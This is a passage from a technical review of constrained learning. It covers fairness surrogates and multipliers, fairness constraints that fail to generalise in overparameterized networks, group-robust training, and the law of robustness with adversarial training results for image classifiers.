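Yao and colleagues define the *surrogate-fairness gap* as the real difference minus the surrogate difference. Under a linear surrogate, a score of 3 counts three times as much as a score of 1, although each leads to one approval. A few very high scores can therefore hide a large difference in decisions. In the test scores of logistic classifiers, Yao and colleagues found such outliers in 7.61% of cases on Adult, 5.12% on COMPAS and 0.82% on Bank Marketing, a dataset for predicting which customers will open a term deposit. The classifier had predicted almost all of these outliers as positive.

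Yao and colleagues' remedy is the scaled sigmoid, which cannot exceed 1 however high the score. If every applicant's surrogate value is within u of the real decision (0 or 1), each group's average is off by at most u, so a surrogate difference of at most τ between groups guarantees a real difference of at most τ + 2u. They state a tighter bound of τ/2 + u, but a result in their first table exceeds it. With the sigmoid scaled by 5, τ is 0.245 and u is 0.007, so the real difference should be at most about 0.13, but it is 0.25.

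Larger networks may have more of these outliers, but the experiment used only linear classifiers, so it cannot show whether they do. There is reason to expect higher scores in general, because a network that classifies every training example correctly can lower its logarithmic loss further by multiplying all its scores by ten. This scaling does not itself create outliers, since every score grows in proportion, and it brings a sigmoid surrogate closer to the real count. In the first table, multiplying the scores by 5 has the same effect as scaling the sigmoid. Greater confidence should therefore help bounded surrogates. Uneven confidence is the danger for linear and hinge surrogates, and a flexible network can produce it more easily because it can raise a few scores separately.

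### Smoothed steps, and the limits they achieved

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, tested how closely the real limit follows the one imposed on the surrogate. They required the lower group's rate of positive predictions to be at least δ times the higher group's, as in the American "four-fifths rule", where δ is 0.8. To build their *smoothed step*, they took a straight ramp from 0 at t = −0.5 to 1 at t = 0.5 and rounded its corners by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)). A smaller μ gives sharper corners.

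The experiments used a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons on Adult, and a linear model on a dataset of law students. Without scaling, the smoothed step nearly achieved the requested ratios, but the sigmoid fell far short. With both surrogates scaled by 50, the achieved ratios closely matched the requested ones.

The limited range of the network's output probably explains the unscaled sigmoid's poor result. The output lies between 0 and 1, so with a decision threshold of one half, t runs only from −0.5 to 0.5. Over that range the sigmoid rises from 0.38 to 0.62, so the ratio of two group averages can never fall below about 0.61, and every network satisfies a requested ratio of 0.6. A network could even satisfy a requested ratio of 0.8 while confidently predicting a high income for 30% of men and no women, because the surrogate averages would be 0.45 and 0.38, a ratio of 0.84.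 By contrast, the smoothed step covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1 over the same interval.

In Khatti and colleagues' tables, the real constraint held to within rounding on both datasets, for required ratios of 0.8 and 0.9. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, a ratio of 0.36, so a ratio of 0.8 is a demanding requirement. The network met it with 81.4% accuracy. With a second fairness constraint added, accuracy fell to 75.7%, only 0.1 points above the accuracy of predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000, which satisfies a ratio constraint trivially. These results are for the training data, but Khatti and colleagues report similar ones on test data.

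Scaling makes the surrogate sharper, but also flatter away from the threshold, so confident cases get almost no gradient. Yao and colleagues warn that too much scaling makes training harder. Khatti and colleagues did not find this with their algorithm, but one run on Adult took over six hours with the smoothed step, compared with about two and a half with the covariance surrogate.

The paper also states a bound of τ + u, but the safe bound is τ + 2u. If everyone in one group scores 1 and everyone in the other scores −1, the unscaled sigmoid gives τ = 0.46 and u = 0.27. The stated bound is then 0.73, but the model approves all of one group and none of the other, a difference of 1. With strong scaling, u is close to zero for most cases, so the error matters little in practice.

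### Using the real count to set the multiplier

Even a crude surrogate can be useful if training also checks the real constraint. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, observed that the model's update needs a gradient but the multiplier's update needs only the constraint's value, which is easy to compute for a count. In simplified form, their *proxy-Lagrangian* method is dual ascent in which the model's update lowers ℓ₀ + λℓ̃₁, where ℓ̃₁ is the surrogate violation, and the multiplier's update uses the real violation ℓ₁.

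The surrogate determines the direction the model moves, and the real count adjusts λ, which controls how strongly training pushes in that direction. If the surrogate is too strict, λ still falls as soon as the real constraint holds.

Cotter and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset with linear models. They required each of four groups to have recall of at least 95% of the overall recall. The table shows the two groups that missed this target without a constraint. Both constrained classifiers are random mixtures of three saved models.

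| Training | Test error (%) | Women's recall, % of overall | Black people's recall, % of overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Hinge in both updates | 15.5 | 106 | 111 |
| Hinge for the model, real count for λ | 14.2 | 94.4 | 94.9 |

When both updates used the hinge, training overshot the target and increased the error. The proxy method came very close to 95% with no measurable loss of accuracy. It reached 95.0% for both groups on the training data and fell slightly short only on new data.

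Their theorem is weaker than this result. It bounds the mixture's average violation of the real constraint, but it compares the loss only with the best model that satisfies the *surrogate* constraints. The bound is useful only if the main loss keeps a substantial share of the total weight, and to ensure this the theorem requires some model to satisfy every surrogate constraint with a margin. As argued earlier for limits in both directions, convex upper bounds may leave no such model, however rich the class. With the standard hinge, the constraints for women and men in this experiment already conflict because the two groups cover everyone. The proxy method worked anyway. The conflict would keep the hinge-only method's multipliers rising, which may explain why that method overshot.

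*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness* (2018) tests a network with 10 hidden neurons that predicts reoffending on COMPAS under four recall constraints. The largest violation on the training data was 0.115 when the network was trained without constraints, 0.128 with hinge-only training, and 0.041 with the proxy method. On Bank Marketing, where the model was linear, hinge-only training produced a classifier that always predicted the more common class. The hinge was thus too strict for the linear model and ineffective for the network, but the datasets and constraints also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a network.

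The proxy method still depends on a suitable surrogate. With a linear one, a flexible network could respond to a rising multiplier by repeatedly raising the score of an applicant it had already approved, which changes no decision. The theorem rules this out by requiring the surrogate to be at least as large as the real violation. With the hinge, raising an approved applicant's score beyond 1 doesn't reduce the surrogate any further, so the network has to change other applicants' scores instead. *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium* (2019) describes a related failure in an earlier method that used surrogates in both updates. On one measure, that method worked only when regularization kept the model from producing large negative scores, which restricted the functions it could learn.

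## Constraints met on the training data and broken on new data

Setting the multiplier by the real count can make a constraint hold on the training examples, but not necessarily on new ones. A network is *overparameterized* if it has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, as many modern networks do. Suppose a lender requires its model to reject creditworthy applicants equally often in groups A and B. A network that has memorised the right answer for every past applicant rejects none of the creditworthy ones in either group. The constraint therefore holds exactly on the training data, regardless of how the network treats new applicants.

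### How a perfect fit switches off a constraint

Once the two rates are equal, the constraint no longer influences training. Dual ascent lowers the multiplier of a constraint that holds with room to spare, eventually to zero. A fixed penalty on the difference is at its minimum, so it provides no gradient. The same happens with any limit on errors, or on differences in errors between groups, because a perfect fit removes the errors in every group.

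*Demographic parity* avoids this problem because it requires equal rates of positive predictions, whatever the correct answers are. In the Adult census data, the share of high earners is 20 percentage points higher among men than among women, so a network that fits the data perfectly violates the constraint. The constraint's multiplier then keeps rising until the network gets some training examples wrong. The constraint stays active, but it may still fail on new data, because a flexible network could change its answers for a few people it has memorised without changing its general rule.

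### Fairness penalties in narrow and wide networks

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of network size when training with MinDiff, a method in TensorFlow's Responsible AI toolkit. MinDiff adds a fixed-weight penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty measures how differently the network scores the two groups among people who should all get a positive answer.

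In one task, networks had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and the networks missed blond men much more often than blond women. The researchers varied the networks' width from 1 to 64 channels in the first block. Networks with a width of about 11 or more could fit the training data perfectly. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of blond men and blond women that the networks missed in test photographs.

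| Width | Can fit the training data perfectly | Difference without penalty | Difference with the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 7 | No | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | Yes | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 55 | Yes | 44.1 | 41.9 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

Veldanda and colleagues conclude that MinDiff works only in networks too small to fit the data. In these results, the contrast between small and large networks depends on widths 5 and 7, because the reduction at width 9 is about the same as at widths 19 and 55. The contrast was clearer on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where stronger penalties greatly reduced the difference in small models but had no effect in large ones. The training records also support their explanation. A large CelebA network reached zero loss after about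 20,000 of its 48,000 training steps, and the difference between men and women on the training data disappeared at the same point.

Without a penalty, the widest CelebA networks had a slightly smaller difference than the narrowest. Greater width therefore did not worsen the violation in this experiment, but it made the penalty less effective.

### Chest X-rays and faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tried several kinds of penalty on larger networks. One network diagnosed five conditions from chest X-rays in the CheXpert dataset. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

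| Training method | Training images | Held-out images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on unequal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Penalty on unequal error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on unequal rates of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Minimising the loss of the worse-off sex | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

The network without a penalty already performed almost equally well for both sexes on the training images, so the penalties had little to correct. On the test images, two of the penalties considerably increased the difference between the sexes. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that large networks overfit to fairness objectives.

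The test set, however, has only 234 images, while the held-out set has about 44,700. On the held-out set, every method had a difference of about 0.01 or less, which suggests that the penalties did little good or harm. The increases on the test set could be mostly noise, or they could reflect its different labels, which radiologists supplied. A perfect fit also cannot explain the poor result of the penalty on unequal rates of positive predictions. That penalty enforces a version of demographic parity, which need not equalise AUC.

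The penalty on unequal losses reduced the difference between the sexes from 0.088 to 0.016 for one lung condition, consolidation, but the differences between age groups grew. This is an example of *fairness gerrymandering*, in which a model meets a constraint on one attribute at the expense of another. For instance, a network could raise its average for women by improving only its diagnoses of young women. A more flexible network has more ways to do this while still meeting a constraint on sex alone.

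The evidence from face recognition is stronger because the test set has 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people. The researchers tried to reduce the accuracy gap between men and women by training the network to separate women's faces from one another more clearly. On new photographs of people from the training data, the gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On photographs of people the network had never seen, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. On another dataset, labeled by race, the same training change reduced accuracy by 2.6 points for Indian faces and 4.6 points for Asian faces.

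### Training for the worst group

Developers can also protect small groups by minimising the highest loss of any group. This is equivalent to finding the lowest limit that every group's loss can meet, with a multiplier for each group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied this method, called group DRO, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background will get those images wrong. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" usually signal that the sentences contradict each other.

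The table shows test accuracy for the worst group, in percent. The strong weight penalty discourages large weights, and early stopping ends training before the network fits all the training data.

| Dataset | Regularization | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
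| CelebA | Default | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Default | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With default settings, ordinary training and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly. Group DRO therefore had almost nothing to improve, and it did no better than ordinary training on CelebA and MultiNLI. It helped by 17 points on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the results as showing no improvement.

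Regularization alone lowered the worst group's accuracy in most cases. A network that cannot fit everything will misclassify some training examples, and ordinary training leaves those errors in the small groups, where they hardly affect the average. With the strong weight penalty on CelebA, ordinary training classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. Combining group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by about one to three points. The weight penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

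Small groups still generalised worse. On Waterbirds, even with the strong weight penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that developers tune. The added term is about five times as large for a group of 56 as for a group of 1,387, the number of blond men in the CelebA training data. It works like the safety margin described earlier, but its size varies by group.

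A follow-up, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), varied model size while giving small groups more weight in training. In experiments on two image datasets, making the model much larger than it needed to be to fit the training data perfectly could raise test error in small groups, even as average error fell. Extra weight has little effect once a network fits an example, because multiplying a loss near zero by ten still leaves it near zero. A large network can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the few exceptions. The outcome depends on the relative sizes of the groups and on how informative the shortcut is. Discarding some majority examples helped large models, probably because exceptions then make up a larger share of the data and the shortcut becomes less useful.

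### What later work changed

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) supports the basic finding. It measured the gap between training and test fairness for networks trained on COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute, and found that neural networks overfit to fairness measures by an amount that depends on both the data and the training algorithm. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) adds another reason for poor results in small groups. It proves that relying on a shortcut can lower the average loss on new data from the same distribution. In that case, more data of the same kind would not remove the shortcut, because the shortcut does not come from sampling error.

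*STaR-DRO* (2026) qualifies the older results on model size. It tested group-robust training on language models from three families and found the largest benefits in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On that model, standard group DRO gave lower validation losses than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which gives extra weight only to groups with excess loss, reduced group losses by a further 34.4% on average. The paper suggests that a model needs enough capacity to benefit from group-robust training. This can be consistent with the 2019 experiments, where group-robust training failed because the training loss had almost vanished. If fine-tuning leaves some loss in the difficult groups, giving them extra weight can still reduce it.

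### Stopping short of a perfect fit

Veldanda and colleagues tested whether regularization could restore the effect of MinDiff. After training, they chose separate decision thresholds for men and women on validation data so that the two groups' rates of missed cases differed by at most 10 percentage points. They then compared the remaining error rates on CelebA, in percent.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
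|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff with weak weight penalty | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff with early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff with flooding | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

*Flooding* keeps the ordinary loss near a chosen positive level by reversing the direction of training whenever the loss falls below it. With flooding or early stopping, the widest network did best. The comparison uses these regularizers only together with MinDiff, so it does not isolate the effect of the fairness penalty. The results of Sagawa and colleagues suggest that regularization alone would not be enough, though the researchers did not adjust the thresholds afterwards.

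Early stopping worked much better on CelebA when it tracked the ordinary validation loss than when it tracked the total loss. For the widest network, the errors were 4.70% and 6.80% respectively. Flooding helped only slightly on Waterbirds. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) says there is still no widely accepted method for training deep networks under constraints.

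### Setting the multipliers on separate data

Another remedy is to fit the network's weights on one dataset and the multipliers on another, as Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) do in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. Their method adjusts the weights to lower the Lagrangian on the training set, but raises a multiplier whenever the constraint fails on the validation set. A network that has memorised the training set can still fail on the validation set, so the constraint remains active.

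The true value of each constraint then differs from its validation value by less than

$$B\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10\tilde B/\epsilon)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here m is the number of constraints, N is the number of validation examples, and B is the range of the constraint losses. B̃ is the largest absolute value of any loss, ε is the accuracy of the multiplier updates, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The number of parameters in the network does not appear in the bound. With N = 10,000, B = B̃ = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.02 for one constraint, 0.04 for four and 0.19 for a hundred.

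The proof restricts the multipliers to a finite grid, and training on the first dataset gives one model for each grid point. The list of possible models is therefore fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. Its length depends on the number of multipliers, not on the size of the network.

Small groups weaken the bound. If a group makes up 10% of the data, each member counts ten times in a constraint on the group's rate, so B is about 10. With four such constraints and the same 10,000 examples, the bound exceeds 0.4. Model size still affects the bound on the main loss and the condition under which the theorem guarantees a small violation on the validation set. As in other versions of the method, the guarantee applies to a random mixture of saved models.

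In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used a simpler algorithm without the guarantee and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table compares using all the data for both purposes with using half for each. A negative violation means every constraint held with a margin.

| Dataset | Model | Test violation, shared data | Test violation, split data | Test error, shared data (%) | Test error, split data (%) |
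|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Linear | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Business records | Lattice | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Adult | Network | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
| COMPAS | Network | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3 | 37.8 |

The COMPAS network shows why separate data can help. Without any constraint, it exceeded the limit by only 0.004 on its training data but by 0.046 on test data. Constrained training on shared data therefore had little violation to correct, and the network still exceeded the limit by 0.038 on test data. Splitting the data removed most of the remaining violation but increased the error rate, as expected when only half of the examples are used to train the weights. In a simulation with networks of 5, 10 and 100 hidden neurons, splitting helped most with the largest network.

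Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the fairness penalties to held-out X-rays, but the average test difference in AUC between the sexes rose from 0.047 to between 0.054 and 0.091. They used the held-out images to adjust all the network's weights, whereas Cotter and colleagues used the second dataset to adjust only one multiplier per constraint. Overfitting to the held-out images cannot fully explain the result, since the difference did not shrink on those images either. Cherepanova and colleagues also blame the penalties, which are poor substitutes for a limit on the difference in AUC.

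Adjusting a few numbers on fresh data after training can also work, as it did with the separate thresholds for men and women. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) studies models that return a set of possible labels instead of one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set includes the right label. Choosing a separate threshold for each group on calibration data improved the worst group's coverage more than robust training did. Robust training tended to make that group's sets smaller, but the paper describes its evidence as too weak to rank the training methods. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a method that enforces group constraints on the model's outputs while it is in use, either within each batch or cumulatively over many batches.

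### Constraints that must hold with probability one

All these methods limit averages over groups. Boero and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold on almost every input. They show that accurate estimates of averages are not enough to find the best solution under this requirement.

The usual condition for learning is *uniform convergence*, meaning that sample averages approach the true averages at a known rate for every model in the class at once. In the example from the first section, the task is to bring θ as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any x that can occur. The loss is (θ − 1)², the true solution is θ = 0, and the best loss is 1. Uniform convergence holds here because the loss does not depend on the data and the average of θ − x is easy to estimate. But the sample solution is the smallest x in the sample, which approaches zero more slowly the rarer small values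 are.

If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the error in the loss shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of samples. If instead the probability of a value below x is about e^(−1/x) for small x, the smallest of N samples is about 1/ln N. A thousand samples then give θ ≈ 0.14 and an error of 0.27 in the loss. A million samples give θ ≈ 0.07 and an error of 0.14, so a thousand times as much data halves the error. The larger sample's solution breaks the rule on only about one input in a million, but those rare inputs determine the true optimum, and no fixed sample size is enough for every distribution.

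When every input has its own constraint, each input z has a multiplier λ(z), which equals the importance of z to the solution divided by the probability of z. Suppose hard prompts make up 1% of the data but together matter as much as all the others. Their multipliers are then about 50 times the average, while the rest are about half the average. In a sample of 1,000, about ten hard prompts have half the total weight, so the solution depends heavily on which ten are drawn. In the example with θ, all the importance is at x = 0, which has probability zero, so the multiplier there is infinite.

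If no multiplier exceeds γ, the error in the estimated dual value is at most 2ζ₀ + γζ, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the main loss and the constraint. Developers can enforce this cap by *clipping* the multipliers, which means resetting any value above γ to γ. Boero and colleagues prove that clipping is equivalent to letting the model exceed each limit with a penalty of γ per unit of violation. The model then violates only the constraints that would raise the main loss most if met.

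Clipping improves generalisation, but the constraint is no longer satisfied exactly. With uniform x in the θ example, the clipped solution is θ = 2/(2 + γ). A cap of γ = 18 gives θ = 0.1, which breaks the rule on 10% of inputs, and a cap of 198 breaks it on 1%. A higher cap comes closer to the original constraint but multiplies the sampling error by a larger number.

Boero and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding problem. Most of the problems came from the MBPP benchmark and far fewer from the HumanEval benchmark. The constraint limited the logarithmic loss on every example, and the HumanEval examples received larger multipliers, as the theory predicts. On HumanEval, the clipped version reduced the test loss by 11.2% and improved accuracy by 10.0% compared with ordinary training. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy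 fell by only 0.7% because most of the increase came from examples that the network still classified correctly.

Without clipping, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5. This is a large improvement in the worst cases, but at a loss of 1.5 the network still assigned the correct answer a probability of only 22%. The experiment did not vary the size of the network.

### How much data a richer class needs

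For a model that satisfies the constraint on every training example and has the lowest loss among such models, Boero and colleagues bound the distance between its true loss and the best feasible loss P* by

$$M\nu_0+M\nu\,\mathbb E[\lambda]+3\zeta_0+\gamma\zeta.$$

The first two terms are the duality gap bound for this problem, with separate parametrization gaps ν₀ and ν for the main loss and the constraint. These terms shrink as the class becomes richer, while the sampling errors ζ₀ and ζ usually grow unless the amount of data grows too. The problem requires the constraint to hold with probability one, but the theorem guarantees it only on all but a small share ζ_I of new inputs, where ζ_I is the sampling error of the violation rate. The guarantee weakens when the class is too rich for its data.

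Suppose a network of width w, trained on N examples, has an approximation error of 1/w and a sampling error of √(w/N), which add up to its total error. With 1,000 examples, the best width is about 16 and the total error is 0.19. Widening the network to 100 reduces the approximation error to 0.01 but raises the total to 0.33. With a million examples, the best width is about 160 and the total error is 0.02.

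Real networks often generalise better than such formulas predict. In the CelebA experiment without a fairness penalty, average test error fell from 5.5% at width 13 to 5.0% at width 64, although both networks could fit the training data perfectly. With regularisation, the widest network also had the lowest error under the 10-point fairness limit. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much data a constraint needs. The size of the smallest protected group is often a better guide, and on Waterbirds that group has 56 images.

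## Robustness, a constraint that requires large models

Greater expressiveness has so far helped with some parts of constraint satisfaction and hindered others. The case for large models is strongest for robustness, because a theorem rules out small ones under certain conditions. A robust model gives nearly the same output when someone changes its input slightly. For example, an image classifier shouldn't mistake a horse for a deer after an attacker alters each pixel by an amount people barely notice.

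The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f measures how sensitive it is to such changes:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\max_{x\ne x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

A model's Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope between any two inputs. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever its score is above zero, its Lipschitz constant is 2, and one input has a score of 0.8. No change to that input smaller than 0.4 can reverse the answer. A limit on the Lipschitz constant applies to every possible input, which is the strongest of the four senses of "satisfied".

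### The price of fitting data smoothly

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Take n training examples, each described by d numbers, whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Consider a class of models with p parameters. With high probability, every model in the class whose average squared training error is at least ε below σ² satisfies

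$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting n examples generally takes about n parameters. With that many, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √d, so it is large for data with many dimensions. Keeping it from growing with d takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many.

The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are pure noise, half +1 and half −1, and the model must fit them perfectly.

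1. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that a smooth function of them rarely strays far from its mean. The chance that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the distribution of the inputs.
2. The mean of f is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. The chance that f outputs that label at a random input is therefore at most 2exp(−d/(2cL²)).
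3. To fit the data, f has to output that label at n/2 independent inputs. The chance of this shrinks roughly as exp(−nd/L²), apart from constants.
4. A class with more functions has more chances to fit. If the parameters have limited precision, the number of functions grows exponentially with p. A fit is plausible only if this growth makes up for the tiny chance in step 3, so p has to be at least of order nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

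For example, if n and d are both 1,000, c is 1 and each of the p parameters can take one of 1,000 values, the class contains 10³ᵖ functions. A perfect fit is very unlikely with fewer parameters than the table gives.

| Lipschitz constant L | Highest chance of the harder label at one input | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 310 |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,400 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 9,000 |

A similar argument applies to real labels, which are only partly noise. A model whose training error is below the noise level must have matched part of the noise, and a smooth function chosen in advance would almost never do that.

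The short formula nd/L² gives figures about 30 times as large as those in the table because it leaves out the constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the bound with explicit constants. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels and a network with 60,000 parameters, the strongest lower bound it gives on the Lipschitz constant is about 0.03. But typical inputs are about 1.4 apart, so any function that outputs +1 at one and −1 at another must have a constant of at least about 1.4. The theorem therefore shows how the required size grows with n and d, but it can't be used to calculate how many parameters a given network needs.

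### When the law applies

The law depends on noise in the labels. Without noise, a small class of functions might contain the smooth function that produced the labels, which would fit them perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that developers could avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Early stopping, which helped with fairness constraints in the previous section, is an alternative to a larger network here too.

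The weights must also be bounded, because Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without this restriction for two-layer networks with common activation functions, up to one logarithmic factor.

Isoperimetry is a stronger assumption. It holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, but it may not hold for photographs or text. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, but its bound for arbitrary bounded data is of order √(n/p). Without the factor d, the bound no longer implies that smooth fitting takes more parameters than plain fitting. Peter weakens the assumption instead of dropping it, allowing data with heavier tails. The original rate then holds as long as the network has no more than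 roughly 61 parameters per example, or fewer once logarithmic factors are counted. In much larger networks, the guarantee is weaker for some of these distributions.

Finally, the law concerns only the steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small, because it can be almost flat at typical inputs and steep only in rare places. The nd parameters are needed to make the function smooth everywhere, so a constraint that only had to hold for most inputs might not need that many.

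### Why size is not sufficient

About nd parameters are enough to fit the data smoothly. One way is to store every training example and place a smooth bump of radius 1 around each, with height equal to the example's label. This takes n(d + 1) numbers, or about a million in the numerical case above. But a new random input is almost certain to be more than 1 away from every stored example, where the function outputs zero, so the fit doesn't generalize to new inputs.

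Large networks can also fail to be smooth. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on models with only a trained final layer on top of fixed random features. By their measure of sensitivity, these models remained non-robust however many parameters they had. A different type of model reached the level the law permits once it had about nd parameters.

Developers also cannot train a large robust network and then compress it into a small one that is equally smooth. Bubeck and Sellke show that the size of the original network can improve the bound for the compressed one by at most a logarithmic factor.

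### Robust image classifiers

The main way to make a network robust is *adversarial training*, in which developers repeatedly attack the network and train it on the altered inputs. In early experiments that Bubeck and Sellke discuss, Madry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes this way on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. At around 200,000 parameters, accuracy on attacked images jumped from 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90%, and it reached about 95% at 3 million.

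To compare this with the law, Bubeck and Sellke replaced the 784 pixels with an "effective dimension" between 15 and 150, because images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The law suggests between 1 and 10 million parameters, which is closer to the experimental result than the tens of thousands needed for plain fitting. For ImageNet, with 14 million photographs, a similar calculation gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robust network for that task had in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke called the discussion highly speculative. The ImageNet figure assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but they also cite an estimate of about 40, which would reduce nd to about 560 million, a size networks had already reached.

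Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of size more systematically. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and let an attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. To fit their scaling laws, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Their best network came from a later, larger training run and classified 73.71% of attacked images correctly, a record at the time.

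Model size was not always the limiting factor in these experiments. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and an accuracy of 70.69% on attacked images. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% because it trained on more data. When the synthetic images were good, it was most efficient to increase model size and data at about the same rate.

The fitted curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly.

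People failed on some of these images because the attack had changed what the picture showed. The researchers judged 727 of the 10,000 test images invalid for this reason. An attacked photograph of a horse, for example, might no longer look like a horse. The written constraint still requires the original label, so a model that satisfied it exactly would have to give answers most people would consider wrong. Making the model larger can't correct this mistake in the constraint. Without the invalid images, the best network's accuracy was 79.49%.

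Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust image models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% of unaltered images for the best ordinary model. Across four benchmarks, robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

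### Size without robustness training

Larger image models cope better with mild changes to images, even without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on images with shifted colours, overlaid patterns, noise and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an error rate about 13 percentage points lower, counting only images the model had classified correctly before the change. This figure barely changed when they separated the effect of model size from that of data volume. But none of these tests searched for the worst change to a particular image, so they provide little evidence about the constraint in the theorem.

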